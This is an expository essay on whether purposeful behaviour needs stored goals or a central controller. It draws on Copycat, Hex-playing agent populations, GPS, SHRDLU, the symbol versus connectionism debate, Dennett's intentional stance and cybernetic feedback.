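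The answer now depends on which part of iijjkk has a bridge to the c in abc. A bridge to the last k alone needs no slippage. A bridge to the pair kk needs "letter" to slip to "group", but it covers more of the string and is consistent with the bridges from a to ii and from b to jj. The two bridges compete, and the stronger one is more likely to win. If the bridge to the pair wins, the temperature falls further and a codelet translates the rule into "Replace the rightmost group by its successor", which gives iijjll. If the other bridge is in place when the program stops, the answer is iijjkl.

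Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988), in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, printed a run on a close relative of this puzzle, ssrrqqpp. The program first built a bridge from the a in abc to the leftmost s. A rival bridge to the pair ss then replaced it, with four similarities in its favour against one. The program could next match the strings from left to right and treat the alphabet as running backwards, or match them crosswise and keep the alphabet running forwards. The two readings were equally strong, and the crosswise one lost by "an unlucky throw of the dice". This run's answer was ssrrqqoo, but other runs often gave ttrrqqpp, so the paper warns that showing a single run is somewhat misleading.

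### The parallel terraced scan

Hofstadter calls this search method the "parallel terraced scan". It is parallel because codelets with different aims take turns so quickly that the program is testing many possible structures at once. It is terraced because each test has stages, and only structures that pass a quick first check get a longer one that uses more computation.

Suppose there are 100 possible structures and three stages of testing, which take 1, 10 and 100 units of work per structure. Putting every structure through all three stages would take 11,100 units. If only one structure in ten passes each of the first two stages, each stage takes 100 units, or 300 in all. However, a good structure may look bad at first and fail the first test. Copycat reduces this risk by making the early decisions partly random and by allowing codelets to propose the same structure again.

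Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, illustrate the idea with a friend who is late for dinner. At first the host thinks of traffic or trouble with parking. After two hours the host is phoning hospitals and wondering whether the invitation was for another day. These explanations were possible from the beginning, but it would have been absurd to consider them all at once. Foraging ants behave similarly, in that most follow the strongest scent trails while a few continue to wander. Mitchell (2005) extends this parallel to the immune system in *Self-Awareness and Control in Decentralized Systems*.

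In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, Mitchell and Hofstadter also support the strategy by citing a mathematical result about a gambler facing a slot machine with two arms, whose rates of payment are unknown. The gambler does best by increasingly favouring the arm that has paid more, without completely abandoning the other. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because a slot machine pays out real money, whereas Copycat's scouts only estimate promise, by standards that the programmers chose.

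### What happens at the end of the alphabet

The puzzle "abc changes to abd; what does xyz change to?" shows how the temperature works. In the run that Mitchell and Hofstadter printed in the same paper, Copycat first treated xyz just like abc. It built bridges from a to x, b to y and c to z, and the temperature dropped almost to zero. Then the program tried to replace z with its successor and failed because z has none.

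The failure sent the temperature back to 100, so codelets could easily break up existing structures. It also strongly activated the concept of z, and this activation spread to "last letter of the alphabet" and then to "first letter of the alphabet". After some failed attempts, codelets built a bridge between a and z, as the first and last letters. This bridge reversed left and right, and the other parts of the reading began to reverse too. The program regrouped xyz as a sequence running backwards from z, and the temperature fell to 60 and then much lower. The rule became "Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer was wyz.

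Many people find wyz an elegant answer, because abc sits at one end of the alphabet and xyz at the other. But Mitchell and Hofstadter say that on most runs the bridge between a and z never forms or soon breaks. At that stage of the program's development, wyz was rare, and the more common answers were xyd, yyz and an unchanged xyz.

Copycat's recovery is more like purposeful behaviour than anything in Hofstadter's time-sharing computer, which did nothing to correct its own slowdown. A high temperature loosens the existing structures, and the search continues until a better set lowers the temperature again. But the program has no lasting memory of its failures, because every run starts from the same state and the Slipnet keeps nothing from earlier runs.

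*Metacat Home Page* (Marshall, 2016) describes a successor called Metacat, the subject of Marshall's 1999 doctoral dissertation at Indiana. Metacat adds a layer that monitors and records structures as they form and break, so the program can detect that it has hit the same obstacle before and try something else. This layer brings Metacat closer to having a central controller, since it uses a summary of the whole run to redirect the work. But codelets also do the monitoring, so Metacat resembles a colony in which some ants respond to the state of the colony.

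### The spread of answers

Because chance enters nearly every decision, Copycat gives different answers on different runs. Its answers for iijjkk include iijjll, the literal iijjkl and oddities such as iijjdd, in which both k's become d's. *Competing Models of Analogy* (Burns and Holyoak, 1994), citing Mitchell's 1993 book, reports that Copycat's most common answer for xyz was xyd, followed by wyz. People given the same puzzle, with instructions that ruled out xya, answered wyz most often. For kji, Copycat and college students had the same three most common answers, kjh, kjj and lji.

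*Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* gives counts for a harder string, mrrjjj. Of 1,000 runs, 705 ended in mrrkkk, which treats the j's as a group and changes them to the next letter. Only 42 ended in mrrjjjj. To reach that answer, the program has to ignore the letters and use the lengths of the groups, 1, 2 and 3. The last length then becomes 4, just as c became d. The average final temperature was 21 for mrrjjjj and 43 for mrrkkk, so the rarer answer had the more coherent structure.

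An earlier set of about 650 runs on mrrjjj produced nine different answers. According to Mitchell and Hofstadter, every run was unique in its details. Some answers were bizarre, such as drrjjj, but the program seldom gave them. The program is a small working example of the Anteater's "regularity of statistics". No one can predict which codelet will run at a given step, yet seven runs in ten arrive at the same answer.

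### How much the designers put in

These results show that a program can solve simple analogies without any part that plans the solution. It is less clear how much the swarm contributed, since people wrote every codelet and chose every concept. *Overview of Copycat* says that the approach relies on "a database of built-in rules rather than examples". Hofstadter and Mitchell also assigned each concept a fixed "depth", and deeper concepts stay active longer and resist slipping more. They gave "opposite" a high value because they had seen that such concepts often led to the best insights. By then they had made up thousands of puzzles to explore what kinds of slippage people find natural. A network built this way very likely contained something useful for reaching wyz.

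The spread of answers also depended on the version of the program. In the 1989 account of the xyz run, wyz was less common than three other answers. In Mitchell's 1993 book, it was the second most common. The designers had continued to revise the program between the two reports, and it cannot learn from one run to the next.

Another objection concerns the temperature, which measures the order in the whole Workspace and affects decisions everywhere in the program. Nothing in "Ant Fugue" does this. An ant smells and touches what is near her and has no access to a colony-wide score. The xyz run makes the objection stronger. The temperature had fallen almost to zero because the structures fitted together well, and it jumped to 100 while they were still in place. The jump came from a special response to being stuck that the designers had included, not from the structures' gradual interaction.

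The temperature still isn't a central controller. It is calculated from the state of the whole system, but it doesn't determine the course of action or what any codelet builds. Its jump to 100 made every structure easier to break but didn't determine what would replace them. The Coderack, another shared component, looks like a central scheduler. Hofstadter and Mitchell reply that it is there because an ordinary computer runs one step at a time. With enough processors, each codelet could run on its own at a speed set by its urgency. That would remove the lottery but not the temperature. Testing a version of Copycat in which each codelet measured order only from nearby structures would show how much the program depends on the global temperature.

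The best reply to the charge that the designers put the answers in is that nobody scripted the route to each answer. No line of code turns iijjkk into iijjll, and the same codelets and concepts work unchanged on kji, xyz and mrrjjj. In the run on mrrjjj that Mitchell describes in detail, the bridge from c to the group of j's twice lost its place to a weaker rival. Each time, other structures that fitted better with the original bridge helped to restore it. The run ended with the answer mrrjjjj at a temperature of 11. The programmers had provided for competition between bridges, but they had not planned this sequence of losses and recoveries.

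This reply shows that the solution is distributed, but not that it has to be. Burns and Holyoak gave the same kind of puzzle to ACME, a program that builds a network of possible pairings and lets it settle by a fixed procedure, with no codelets and no randomness. On kji, ACME produced kjh without help. After Burns and Holyoak adjusted its starting assumptions or removed some of its information, it also produced the other common answers to kji and xyz, including wyz. It even produced zyw for xyz, an answer that some people give but that Copycat had never been reported to give. Good answers are therefore weak evidence for an ant-like design. Copycat's advantage is that its codelets find different readings of a puzzle on their own, whereas Burns and Holyoak had to adjust ACME by hand between runs. They say that chance could vary ACME's settings too.

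Hofstadter and Mitchell are more cautious about goals than this dispute might suggest. They write that Copycat has an "overall goal-oriented quality", which they trace to its built-in preference for coherent structures and deep concepts. But they also say that an outsider who sees a long series of codelets as a single drive towards a particular goal is making a subjective interpretation. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the program's lasting preference for coherence and the second is about apparent plans, such as reversing xyz and trying the other end, which an observer reads into a run afterwards.

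### Ants that play Hex

Hex is a two-player game on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides and tries to join them with an unbroken chain of stones. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so there are no draws. Players need to look ahead to play well, because a chain that seems to be advancing may have a gap that the opponent can close.

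In *Playing HeX with Aunt Hilary*, Bishop, Nasuto and colleagues complain that Hofstadter gives little detail on how an anthill could hold a conversation. They take on the more modest task of getting simple ant-like agents to play Hex. They think earlier swarm programs had handled problems that were technically difficult but conceptually straightforward, and that a strategy game would be a harder test.

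The group's approach grew out of stochastic diffusion search, a method that Bishop introduced in 1989. In its basic form, each agent holds one candidate move. The agent tests the move by playing it and finishing the game with random moves. If its side wins, the agent becomes active. Each inactive agent then picks another agent at random and copies its move if that agent is active. Otherwise, the inactive agent takes a new move at random. After many rounds of these steps, the program plays the move held by the most agents.

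A simplified example shows how this amplifies small differences. Suppose there are only two moves, one that wins 60% of random games and one that wins 40%, and half the agents start with each. About 57.5% of the agents hold the better move after one round and 63% after two, and the share eventually settles near 76%. No agent has compared the two moves or counted wins. The comparison exists only in how many agents hold each move, much as the knowledge in Hofstadter's colony exists in how its ants are spread.

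Random games are a poor guide when the opponent has one very good reply. If a move wins against 19 of the opponent's 20 possible replies, an agent that picks replies at random will find the move successful about 95% of the time, but a competent opponent will choose the one reply that defeats it. This helps explain why the group found that a single population was strong in overall strategy but weak in tactics.

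The group improved the program's tactics by using several interacting populations, which they call a "meta-population", a term borrowed from ecology. While one population searches for a good move, another can search for the opponent's best reply. If the second population gathers on a damaging reply, the move begins to fail its tests and the first population drifts away from it. The program thus looks ahead to the opponent's reply, although each agent only tests one possibility and perhaps copies a neighbour. Bishop and colleagues describe the resulting play as strong.

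The Hex program is better evidence for planning without a planner than for goals without a designer. The choice of move is spread over the agents, but the programmers supplied the rules of Hex, arranged the populations to match the alternating turns, and wrote the aim of winning into the test that every agent applies. An ant in Hofstadter's colony has no such test for whether the colony is doing well.

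Bishop and his colleagues also stop short of Hofstadter's conclusion about minds. They say they have not shown that a population of ants could converse with Achilles. Bishop has argued elsewhere, in sympathy with the philosopher John Searle, that running a program is never enough to produce understanding. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Hofstadter looks for understanding in the whole system, as he did with Aunt Hillary, and he and Mitchell describe Copycat's temperature as reflecting "the current quality of the system's understanding". Stronger play would not settle this disagreement, because on Bishop's view the Hex program would not understand the game however well it played.

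## The opposing case: goals written into a program

Every agent in the Hex program had a test for winning. Researchers in the older tradition of artificial intelligence would say that the program's purpose lies in that test. An aim concerns something that has not happened yet, such as a won game or a full food store, and a future event can't affect the present. So if an aim influences what a system does now, the system must already contain a representation of the wanted outcome and consult it when choosing what to do. On this view, a colony without such a representation has no aims, however useful its behaviour is.

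### Symbols and the processes that act on them

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave this tradition its best-known statement in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbols, which are physical patterns, and joins them into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression "designates" an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can "interpret" an expression that designates a process if it can carry out that process.

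The physical symbol system hypothesis is that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to become generally intelligent. Newell and Simon compared the hypothesis to the germ theory of disease and said that it could turn out to be false. Their evidence was a growing number of working programs, programs that modelled how people solve problems, and the lack of any rival theory specific enough to test. Hofstadter's ant colony, published a few years later, could also be criticised as too vague to test until he and Mitchell built Copycat.

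Aunt Hillary might pass the test for designation, since her caste distribution changes when the Anteater arrives and the colony then behaves differently. But Newell and Simon also required that expressions stay the same until some process changes or deletes them. A caste distribution constantly drifts, and it can easily vanish, as it did in the flood that killed Fermant.

The hypothesis also has a much weaker reading. The reference article *Physical symbol system* explains that if every 0 and 1 in a computer's memory counts as a symbol, the hypothesis is only that intelligence can run on digital hardware. Copycat would then support it as much as any other program would. Hofstadter disputed the stronger reading, in which a program thinks by manipulating symbols that stand for things such as mothers, cups and goals.

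Newell and Simon wrote that to state a problem is to designate a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions. The goal is the test, which the system has before it finds any solution. In chess, the test is checkmate. Anyone who knows the rules can generate legal moves and recognise checkmate, but nobody can generate only winning moves, so a player has to search.

### One problem in sixteen goals

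In the late 1950s, Newell and Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that used a method called means-ends analysis. GPS compared the present state with the goal state, picked out a difference between them, and looked in a table for an operator, meaning an action or rule, that reduced differences of that kind. If it couldn't apply the operator yet, it set a subgoal of making the operator usable.

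A standard illustration is a parent whose son needs to get to school. The difference between the current state and the goal is distance, which driving reduces, but the car needs a new battery. A shop can fit one if the parent explains the problem and pays, but the parent must first phone the shop, and needs its number to do so. Kjellerstrand's *GPS School problem in Picat* gives a modern version with a six-step plan that begins with looking up the number and ends with the drive. Looking up a number does not by itself get a child to school, and only the chain of subgoals explains why the parent does it.

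The web page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace of GPS working on a logic problem, taken from Newell and Simon's 1972 book. The program has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". If R means that it is raining, P that Pat is at home and Q that Quinn is at home, both expressions mean that it is raining and at least one of the two people is at home. GPS has no information about rain or people and works only on the form of the expressions.

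| Current expression | Difference from the target | What GPS does |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swaps the two sides of the "and" |
| (if not P then Q) and R | "If … then" in place of "or" | Rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swaps the two sides of the "or" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | Stops |

The full trace lists sixteen goals, because GPS also records each attempt to apply a rule. One attempt fails because GPS tries to remove the "if … then" with a rule that works only on "and" and "or". GPS would have to remove the "if … then" before it could apply this rule. It rejects that subgoal as no easier than the goal it was supposed to serve, and tries another rule.

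If someone stops the program during the last swap, its list of goals shows why it is exchanging P and Q. The exchange removes a difference in order, which would turn the current expression into the target that a user typed in. GPS used these goals to choose the step, so the explanation isn't one that an onlooker made up afterwards. The rejected subgoal is further evidence that GPS used the list, since GPS rejected it by comparing it with an earlier goal.

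A user can also edit the goal. If the goal were "R and (P or Q)", GPS would need only one rewriting instead of three, with the same rules and table, and nobody would have to specify which steps to drop.

GPS could handle only well-defined problems such as logic, word puzzles and chess, and people had to supply the table that linked differences to operators. Even in GPS, some apparent goals were not on its list of goals. The program tended to avoid detours that made a problem temporarily harder, but no goal in its trace mentioned detours. The tendency came from the way the program compared subgoals.

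### SHRDLU explains itself

Terry Winograd built a program, now known as SHRDLU, that could give this kind of explanation in English. He described it in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971), the published version of his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. SHRDLU controlled a simulated hand that moved toy blocks and pyramids around a table on a screen. A user typed commands and questions, and the program typed replies.

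In the thesis's sample conversation, the user asks for a stack of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. A small green pyramid is sitting on one of the red blocks, so the program moves it out of the way. Later, the user asks why it picked up the pyramid, and asks why again after each answer. The program's answers, in order, are to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build the stack, and "because you asked me to".

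SHRDLU can do this because it keeps parts of the tree of subgoals that it built while carrying out the command. Winograd wrote that this gives the program "some understanding of its own motives". Its record of an event includes the start time, the end time and the reason for the event. SHRDLU doesn't store every time it picked something up on the way to another goal, but works this out from its record of where it put things. When the user asks why it dropped a certain block, the program replies that it can't explain "a non-existent event", because it has no record of dropping anything.

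People explain their own actions less reliably. In experiments on "choice blindness", psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and went on to give reasons for a choice they hadn't made. SHRDLU's explanations therefore look more trustworthy than ours, which makes it a worse model of us. If brains kept a readable list of goals, people should find it easier to say why they did something.

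Stored goals are still easier to inspect and change than a colony's. An engineer can find the goal in GPS or SHRDLU, read it, and replace it, just as an administrator could change a limit of 35 users if the number were in a file. Someone who wanted Aunt Hillary to stop pursuing sugar would have to change how thousands of ants respond to it and recruit one another, and those responses might also help the colony find other food. This advantage matters most to people who have to predict or correct a system, but it doesn't show that every purposeful system needs stored goals.

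Storing a goal in a program also doesn't settle whose goal it is. SHRDLU's chain of reasons ends with the user's request, and the program would have built any other stack the user asked for. Newell and Simon's view explains how a system can hold a purpose and act on it, but in these two programs the purpose came from a person.

### Simon's ant

In "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Simon describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. It climbs a dune at an angle, goes around a pebble, and stops to exchange information with another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon attributes this complexity to the beach. The ant is a simple creature with a general sense of where home lies and a few ways of dealing with obstacles. Another small animal with the same home might take much the same path.

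Simon then proposes that people, like the ant, are quite simple when viewed as behaving systems, and that their behaviour looks complex mainly because their surroundings are. He limits the claim to thinking, and he counts much of what a person remembers as part of the surroundings. Treating memory this way makes the claim much easier to defend, because a chess master differs from a beginner mostly in what she has learnt, which Simon places in her surroundings.

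Hofstadter and Simon both start from a simple ant, but Hofstadter finds the complexity in how the ants are organised, while Simon finds it in the ground they walk on. Hofstadter's ants wander without looking for anything in particular, and any aim belongs to the colony. Simon's ant is itself trying to get home, so its path is more than a random walk and would be straight if there were no pebbles or dunes in the way.

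Experiments on real ants support Simon on this point. A desert ant that has found food normally runs straight back to its nest. If an experimenter moves it from the food to another place, it runs in the direction and for roughly the distance that would have taken it home from the food, then searches for the nest there. The ant must be carrying some record of where home lies, and this record guides it even when it is wrong. So an individual ant can have something close to a stored goal, although this doesn't show that the colony has one.

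### Above and below 100 milliseconds

An ant is very complex at the level of cells and molecules, but Simon thought those details might have little bearing on how it crosses a beach. He took a similar view of the brain in his remark, which Hofstadter reversed, that everything of interest happens above the 100-millisecond level. If that is right, a theory of thinking can treat recognising a face as a single step and begin from its result.

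The timing does restrict what the brain could be doing. A neuron needs at least about a millisecond, and often several, to respond to its inputs, so recognition in 100 milliseconds leaves time for at most about 100 neural steps in a row. Nobody knows how to write a conventional program that recognises a face in 100 simple steps, one at a time, so many neurons must be working at once. This favours Hofstadter's picture of what happens below the line. Simon could accept all of it and still say that a theory of problem solving needn't include it, much as a theory of chess needn't include how players see the board.

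The disagreement is then about whether perception is finished before reasoning begins. GPS receives its logic problem already divided into letters and connectives, and what counts as a letter or a connective never changes while it works. Newell and Simon had good reason to think that people do something similar on such problems, because they took many of GPS's mechanisms from recordings of people who thought aloud while solving them. Copycat's puzzles don't come with their objects already fixed. In iijjkk, whether the last object is the letter k or the pair kk remains undecided until late in the run, and the answer depends on it. A program that had to fix the objects first would skip what the puzzle is meant to test. Simon's boundary therefore suits problems whose parts are given at the start, while Hofstadter's objection applies to problems where the main difficulty is finding the parts.

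### Why thoughts come in families

By the mid-1980s, many researchers were building networks of simple units that pass activity to one another through connections of varying strength. Supporters of this approach, called connectionism, hoped it would replace the symbol-based account of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) is the best-known attack on that hope.

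Their main argument starts from the fact that thoughts come in systematic families. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this easily, because both thoughts use the same three symbols in different positions. With symbols for 20 people and 5 relations, and one rule for combining them, a system can form 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 such thoughts. A network could instead have a separate unit for each thought. An engineer could include all 2,000 units, but could just as easily include the one for "John loves Mary" and leave out the one for "Mary loves John". Such a network can be systematic, but its design doesn't explain why every normal human mind is.

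A connectionist could instead build a network whose states do have parts and positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this network would implement a symbol system, as transistors implement a word processor. *Systematicity redux* states the dilemma: a network that can't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the symbol theory.

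The argument also applies to Hofstadter's active symbols. Suppose the colony's symbols for the Anteater, the Crab and visiting are all active at once. Nothing in "Ant Fugue" determines whether the colony is thinking that the Anteater is visiting the Crab or the reverse. Copycat avoids this problem because its Workspace contains directed bonds and groups with parts, which are the kind of structured expressions that Fodor and Pylyshyn demand. But codelets build these structures without a central planner, so systematic thought may require structure without requiring a planner.

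Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. Paul Smolensky went further in "On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism", published in the same year as Fodor and Pylyshyn's attack. He argued that symbolic rules approximate what the units do, just as Newton's laws describe large objects very well although the underlying physics is quantum mechanics.

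One of Smolensky's examples was a network that answered questions about a simple electric circuit. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it behaved as though it had the laws of electricity written into it, although no unit or group of units contained them. When time was short or the question was inconsistent, its answers departed from those laws in ways that only the units and their connections could explain.

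If this is right, "merely implements" is the wrong description. A programmer can usually ignore the transistors a word processor runs on, because it does what its code specifies on any of them, but someone who ignored the units in Smolensky's network would make wrong predictions about its errors. Human errors in reasoning also depend partly on more than a problem's logical form. People find a logical puzzle about letters and numbers very hard, but most solve a puzzle of the same form about who is old enough to drink. Defenders of symbols can answer that people have stored a special rule about drinking ages, so the finding favours Smolensky but doesn't settle the matter.

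Fodor and Pylyshyn were unimpressed by Smolensky's finer units. They argued that these units still represent things, only in smaller pieces, and that symbol theorists had long broken concepts down into features too. Today's language models are very large networks of simple units, and they easily distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John." This greatly weakens the claim that networks can't behave systematically, but it doesn't show whether training has built something like a symbol system inside them. Researchers are now trying to find out by tracing what the units do.

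### Must a goal be a separable part?

Smolensky wrote that a river fails to be a cognitive system only because it can't satisfy a large range of goals under a large range of conditions. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in a footnote to their paper that this depends on how one counts goals. A river that wants to reach the sea could be said to have a great many, because it must first want to get halfway there, then half of the remaining distance, and so on. For them, the real difference is that people contain states that represent goals and help to cause what people do, whereas rivers contain none.

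Hofstadter could accept that condition, since a high-level team of ants might represent food and help to cause the colony's next move. Newell had also moved some way towards him. In "The Knowledge Level" (1982), he described an agent by its goals, its knowledge and the actions open to it, together with the principle that it will choose an action it knows will lead to one of its goals. An observer can use this to predict a colleague's behaviour without knowing how her brain stores her goals. Newell defined knowledge by what it does rather than by any particular structure, and he noted the likeness to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". He still expected symbols at the level below to produce the behaviour.

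So both sides could attribute a goal to a whole system without first locating it. They disagreed about what was inside the system. A goal is separable if changing it alone would make the system's behaviour reorganise around the new goal. The target in GPS is separable. So is the aim of the Hex program, since the same agents with the same copying rule would play to lose if a programmer reversed the test for winning. A separable goal therefore doesn't require a central controller. Copycat's preference for coherent answers is harder to remove, because it is spread across the temperature, the codelets' estimates of strength and the depths of the concepts.

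Brains may contain both kinds of goal. Neuroscientists can make a well-fed mouse eat greedily by stimulating a small group of neurons in the hypothalamus, which suggests that hunger is at least partly separable. Nobody has found a comparable group of neurons for wanting to finish a novel. Newell and Simon's followers would expect some structure to represent that aim, even if it is hard to locate. Hofstadter would say that there may be no such structure, and that changing the aim could mean changing much of the person.

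## What makes behaviour purposeful: prediction, feedback, selection or an observer

If an aim need not be a separable part of a system, we need another way to tell systems that have aims from those that only behave in an orderly way. Philosophers and engineers have proposed several tests, which give different results even for familiar things like the following four. An ant colony gathers food and repairs its nest. A thermostat turns a boiler on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A hurricane draws heat from a warm sea and keeps its shape for days, although new air constantly passes through it. A pan of boiling water at sea level stays at about 100°C however high the flame is, because the extra heat only makes more steam. Most people would say that the colony has a purpose and the water doesn't, but it is hard to find a test that gives both answers for a good reason.

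### Predicting a system by its goals

Perhaps a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. Dennett's work on this idea goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971). *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares three ways of predicting behaviour. In the physical stance, we rely on what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and expect it to act accordingly.

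In one of Dennett's examples, an onlooker overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone and learns that someone is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour and will buy wine on the way. The onlooker predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who could track every particle might make the same prediction, but would need vastly more information. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with many different movements of the fingers and throat, and the market will react the same way to all of them. A Martian who followed only the movements could miss what they have in common.

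For Dennett, talk of goals is justified only when it gives us predictions that we didn't already have. He is answering the objection that the stance seems to apply too widely, since we can also say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that it is already there. That description doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. He adds that anyone can try the stance on anything, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

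By this standard, boiling water has no goals, because a little physics already predicts what it will do. A forecaster who assumed that a hurricane wants to stay over warm water, which supplies its energy, would keep getting its path wrong, because the surrounding winds steer it, often onto land, where it weakens. Assuming a goal works better for an ant colony. Someone who knows that the colony is short of food, and that a few workers have found syrup, can predict a crowd of ants at the syrup without following any of them.

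The thermostat is a borderline case. Dennett is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he points out that the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "beliefs" are hardly about heat. If engineers gave it several ways to sense the temperature, and had it buy fuel and check for draughts, it could do fewer other jobs, and it would make more sense to say that it had beliefs about a particular room.

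Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would deny that the thermostat has goals. He proposes a "unity condition", on which talk of goals is legitimate only if it unites behaviour that otherwise has nothing in common. He imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical. A single link between a stimulus and a movement explains all of this. Another animal might run after food it smells, swim after food it sees and climb towards food it hears. These episodes have no stimulus or movement in common, but each tends to get the animal fed. The thermostat fails the condition, as the sea creature does, because a single link explains its behaviour. A colony meets the condition if it makes up a shortage of food in several different ways, but not if a single response to scent accounts for everything.

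### Patterns in the dots

A method of prediction can be useful without describing anything real. For example, navigators can steer by pretending that the stars circle the earth. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to show that patterns of belief and desire are more than convenient pretences. He began with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed each row in alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, so that the rows together formed five black squares. It also changed some of the dots at random, from 1% in the clearest picture to 50% in the noisiest.

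Dennett's rule is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits. Another way is to describe the squares and then list the dots that are wrong. The clearest picture has about nine wrong dots, and identifying each takes ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits. With 25% noise, there are about 225 wrong dots, and the list would take 2,250 bits, far more than sending the whole picture. A more efficient code, which uses the fact that most dots in a black square are still black, needs only about 730. (These figures are a standard calculation, not Dennett's.) With 50% noise, knowing where the squares were doesn't help.

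A second set of pictures bears more directly on Hofstadter's colony. Dennett started with black dots scattered around five centres, which formed five blurry patches. A program then repeatedly placed a window three dots high at random on the picture and gave all three dots the colour that most of them had. The patches gradually turned into bars with fairly clear edges, although the program contained no description of a bar or an edge. Fodor thought that the patterns we describe as beliefs must reflect sentence-like structures in the brain. Dennett replied that such order could come instead from "the statistical effect of very many concrete minutiae". This is very close to the view of Hofstadter, whom Dennett thanks, among others, in the paper.

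Dennett also used the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid is on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three "on" neighbours turns on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell turns off. A five-cell shape called a glider travels diagonally across the grid, although no cell moves. In principle, someone could build a computer out of gliders and other shapes and program it to play chess. Predicting its next move from the cells would mean working out the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. A chess player could often guess the move by asking what would help the computer win, even though the cells all follow one local rule and none has any information about chess. However, a person would have had to arrange the cells, so the example shows that simple parts can carry out a plan but not that they can arrive at one by themselves.

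More than one pattern can be real at once. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the colour of the next dot by assuming a pattern of plain bars and allowing for many errors. Brown finds a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but does more work. Both can get rich, and Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which pattern is the true one. Two observers of an ant colony might similarly disagree over whether it is looking for a safer nest or a drier one, yet both predict its moves well.

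*Real Patterns* answers the charge that a colony-level description can only be a fiction, but being compressible isn't the same as being purposeful. The black squares and the steady temperature of boiling water are both real patterns, and neither has a purpose. Dennett also treats simple high-level models as compressed versions of detailed behaviour, and *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work undermines this justification. The colony illustrates one difficulty, since nobody could recover the ants' positions from the statement "the colony is short of food". That statement is a coarse-graining, so what it predicts matters more than how brief it is.

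### Feedback and the way back

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as action that narrows the gap between how things are and how they should be. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth turned this idea into a definition, calling behaviour "teleological" when it is "controlled by the margin of error" between the object's present state and its goal.

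A torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship meets this definition, because it turns whenever the ship is off to one side. A clock doesn't meet it, even though people build clocks for a purpose, because the hands are not heading for any final position. The definition also makes it much less mysterious how a future event could guide the present, since the torpedo responds to where the sound is coming from now, not to the future collision. Newell and Simon's argument for a stored description of the outcome is therefore too strong, because a sensor connected to a rudder can steer the torpedo to the ship without one.

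In a simple case, the system starts with an error of 8 degrees and corrects half of the remaining error at each step, so the error falls to 4, then 2, then 1. If it instead corrects by two and a half times the error, it overshoots, and the error becomes −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, who still have a purpose but correct their movements badly. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

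The thermostat is a model case here, though it was marginal for Dennett and fails Bennett's condition. A colony can qualify too. Hungry larvae beg, workers feed them, and the begging stops, though no ant measures the colony's total shortage. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes a machine that also had no controller. W. Ross Ashby's Homeostat, built in 1947, had four linked electrical units that resisted disturbances together. When a unit's current went out of bounds, that unit tried new settings at random until all four were stable again.

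A hurricane mostly has the opposite kind of feedback. Stronger winds take up more moisture from the sea, and the heat released when it condenses strengthens the winds further. Friction and the supply of heat limit this growth, but nothing in the storm detects how far it is from a goal and corrects for the difference.

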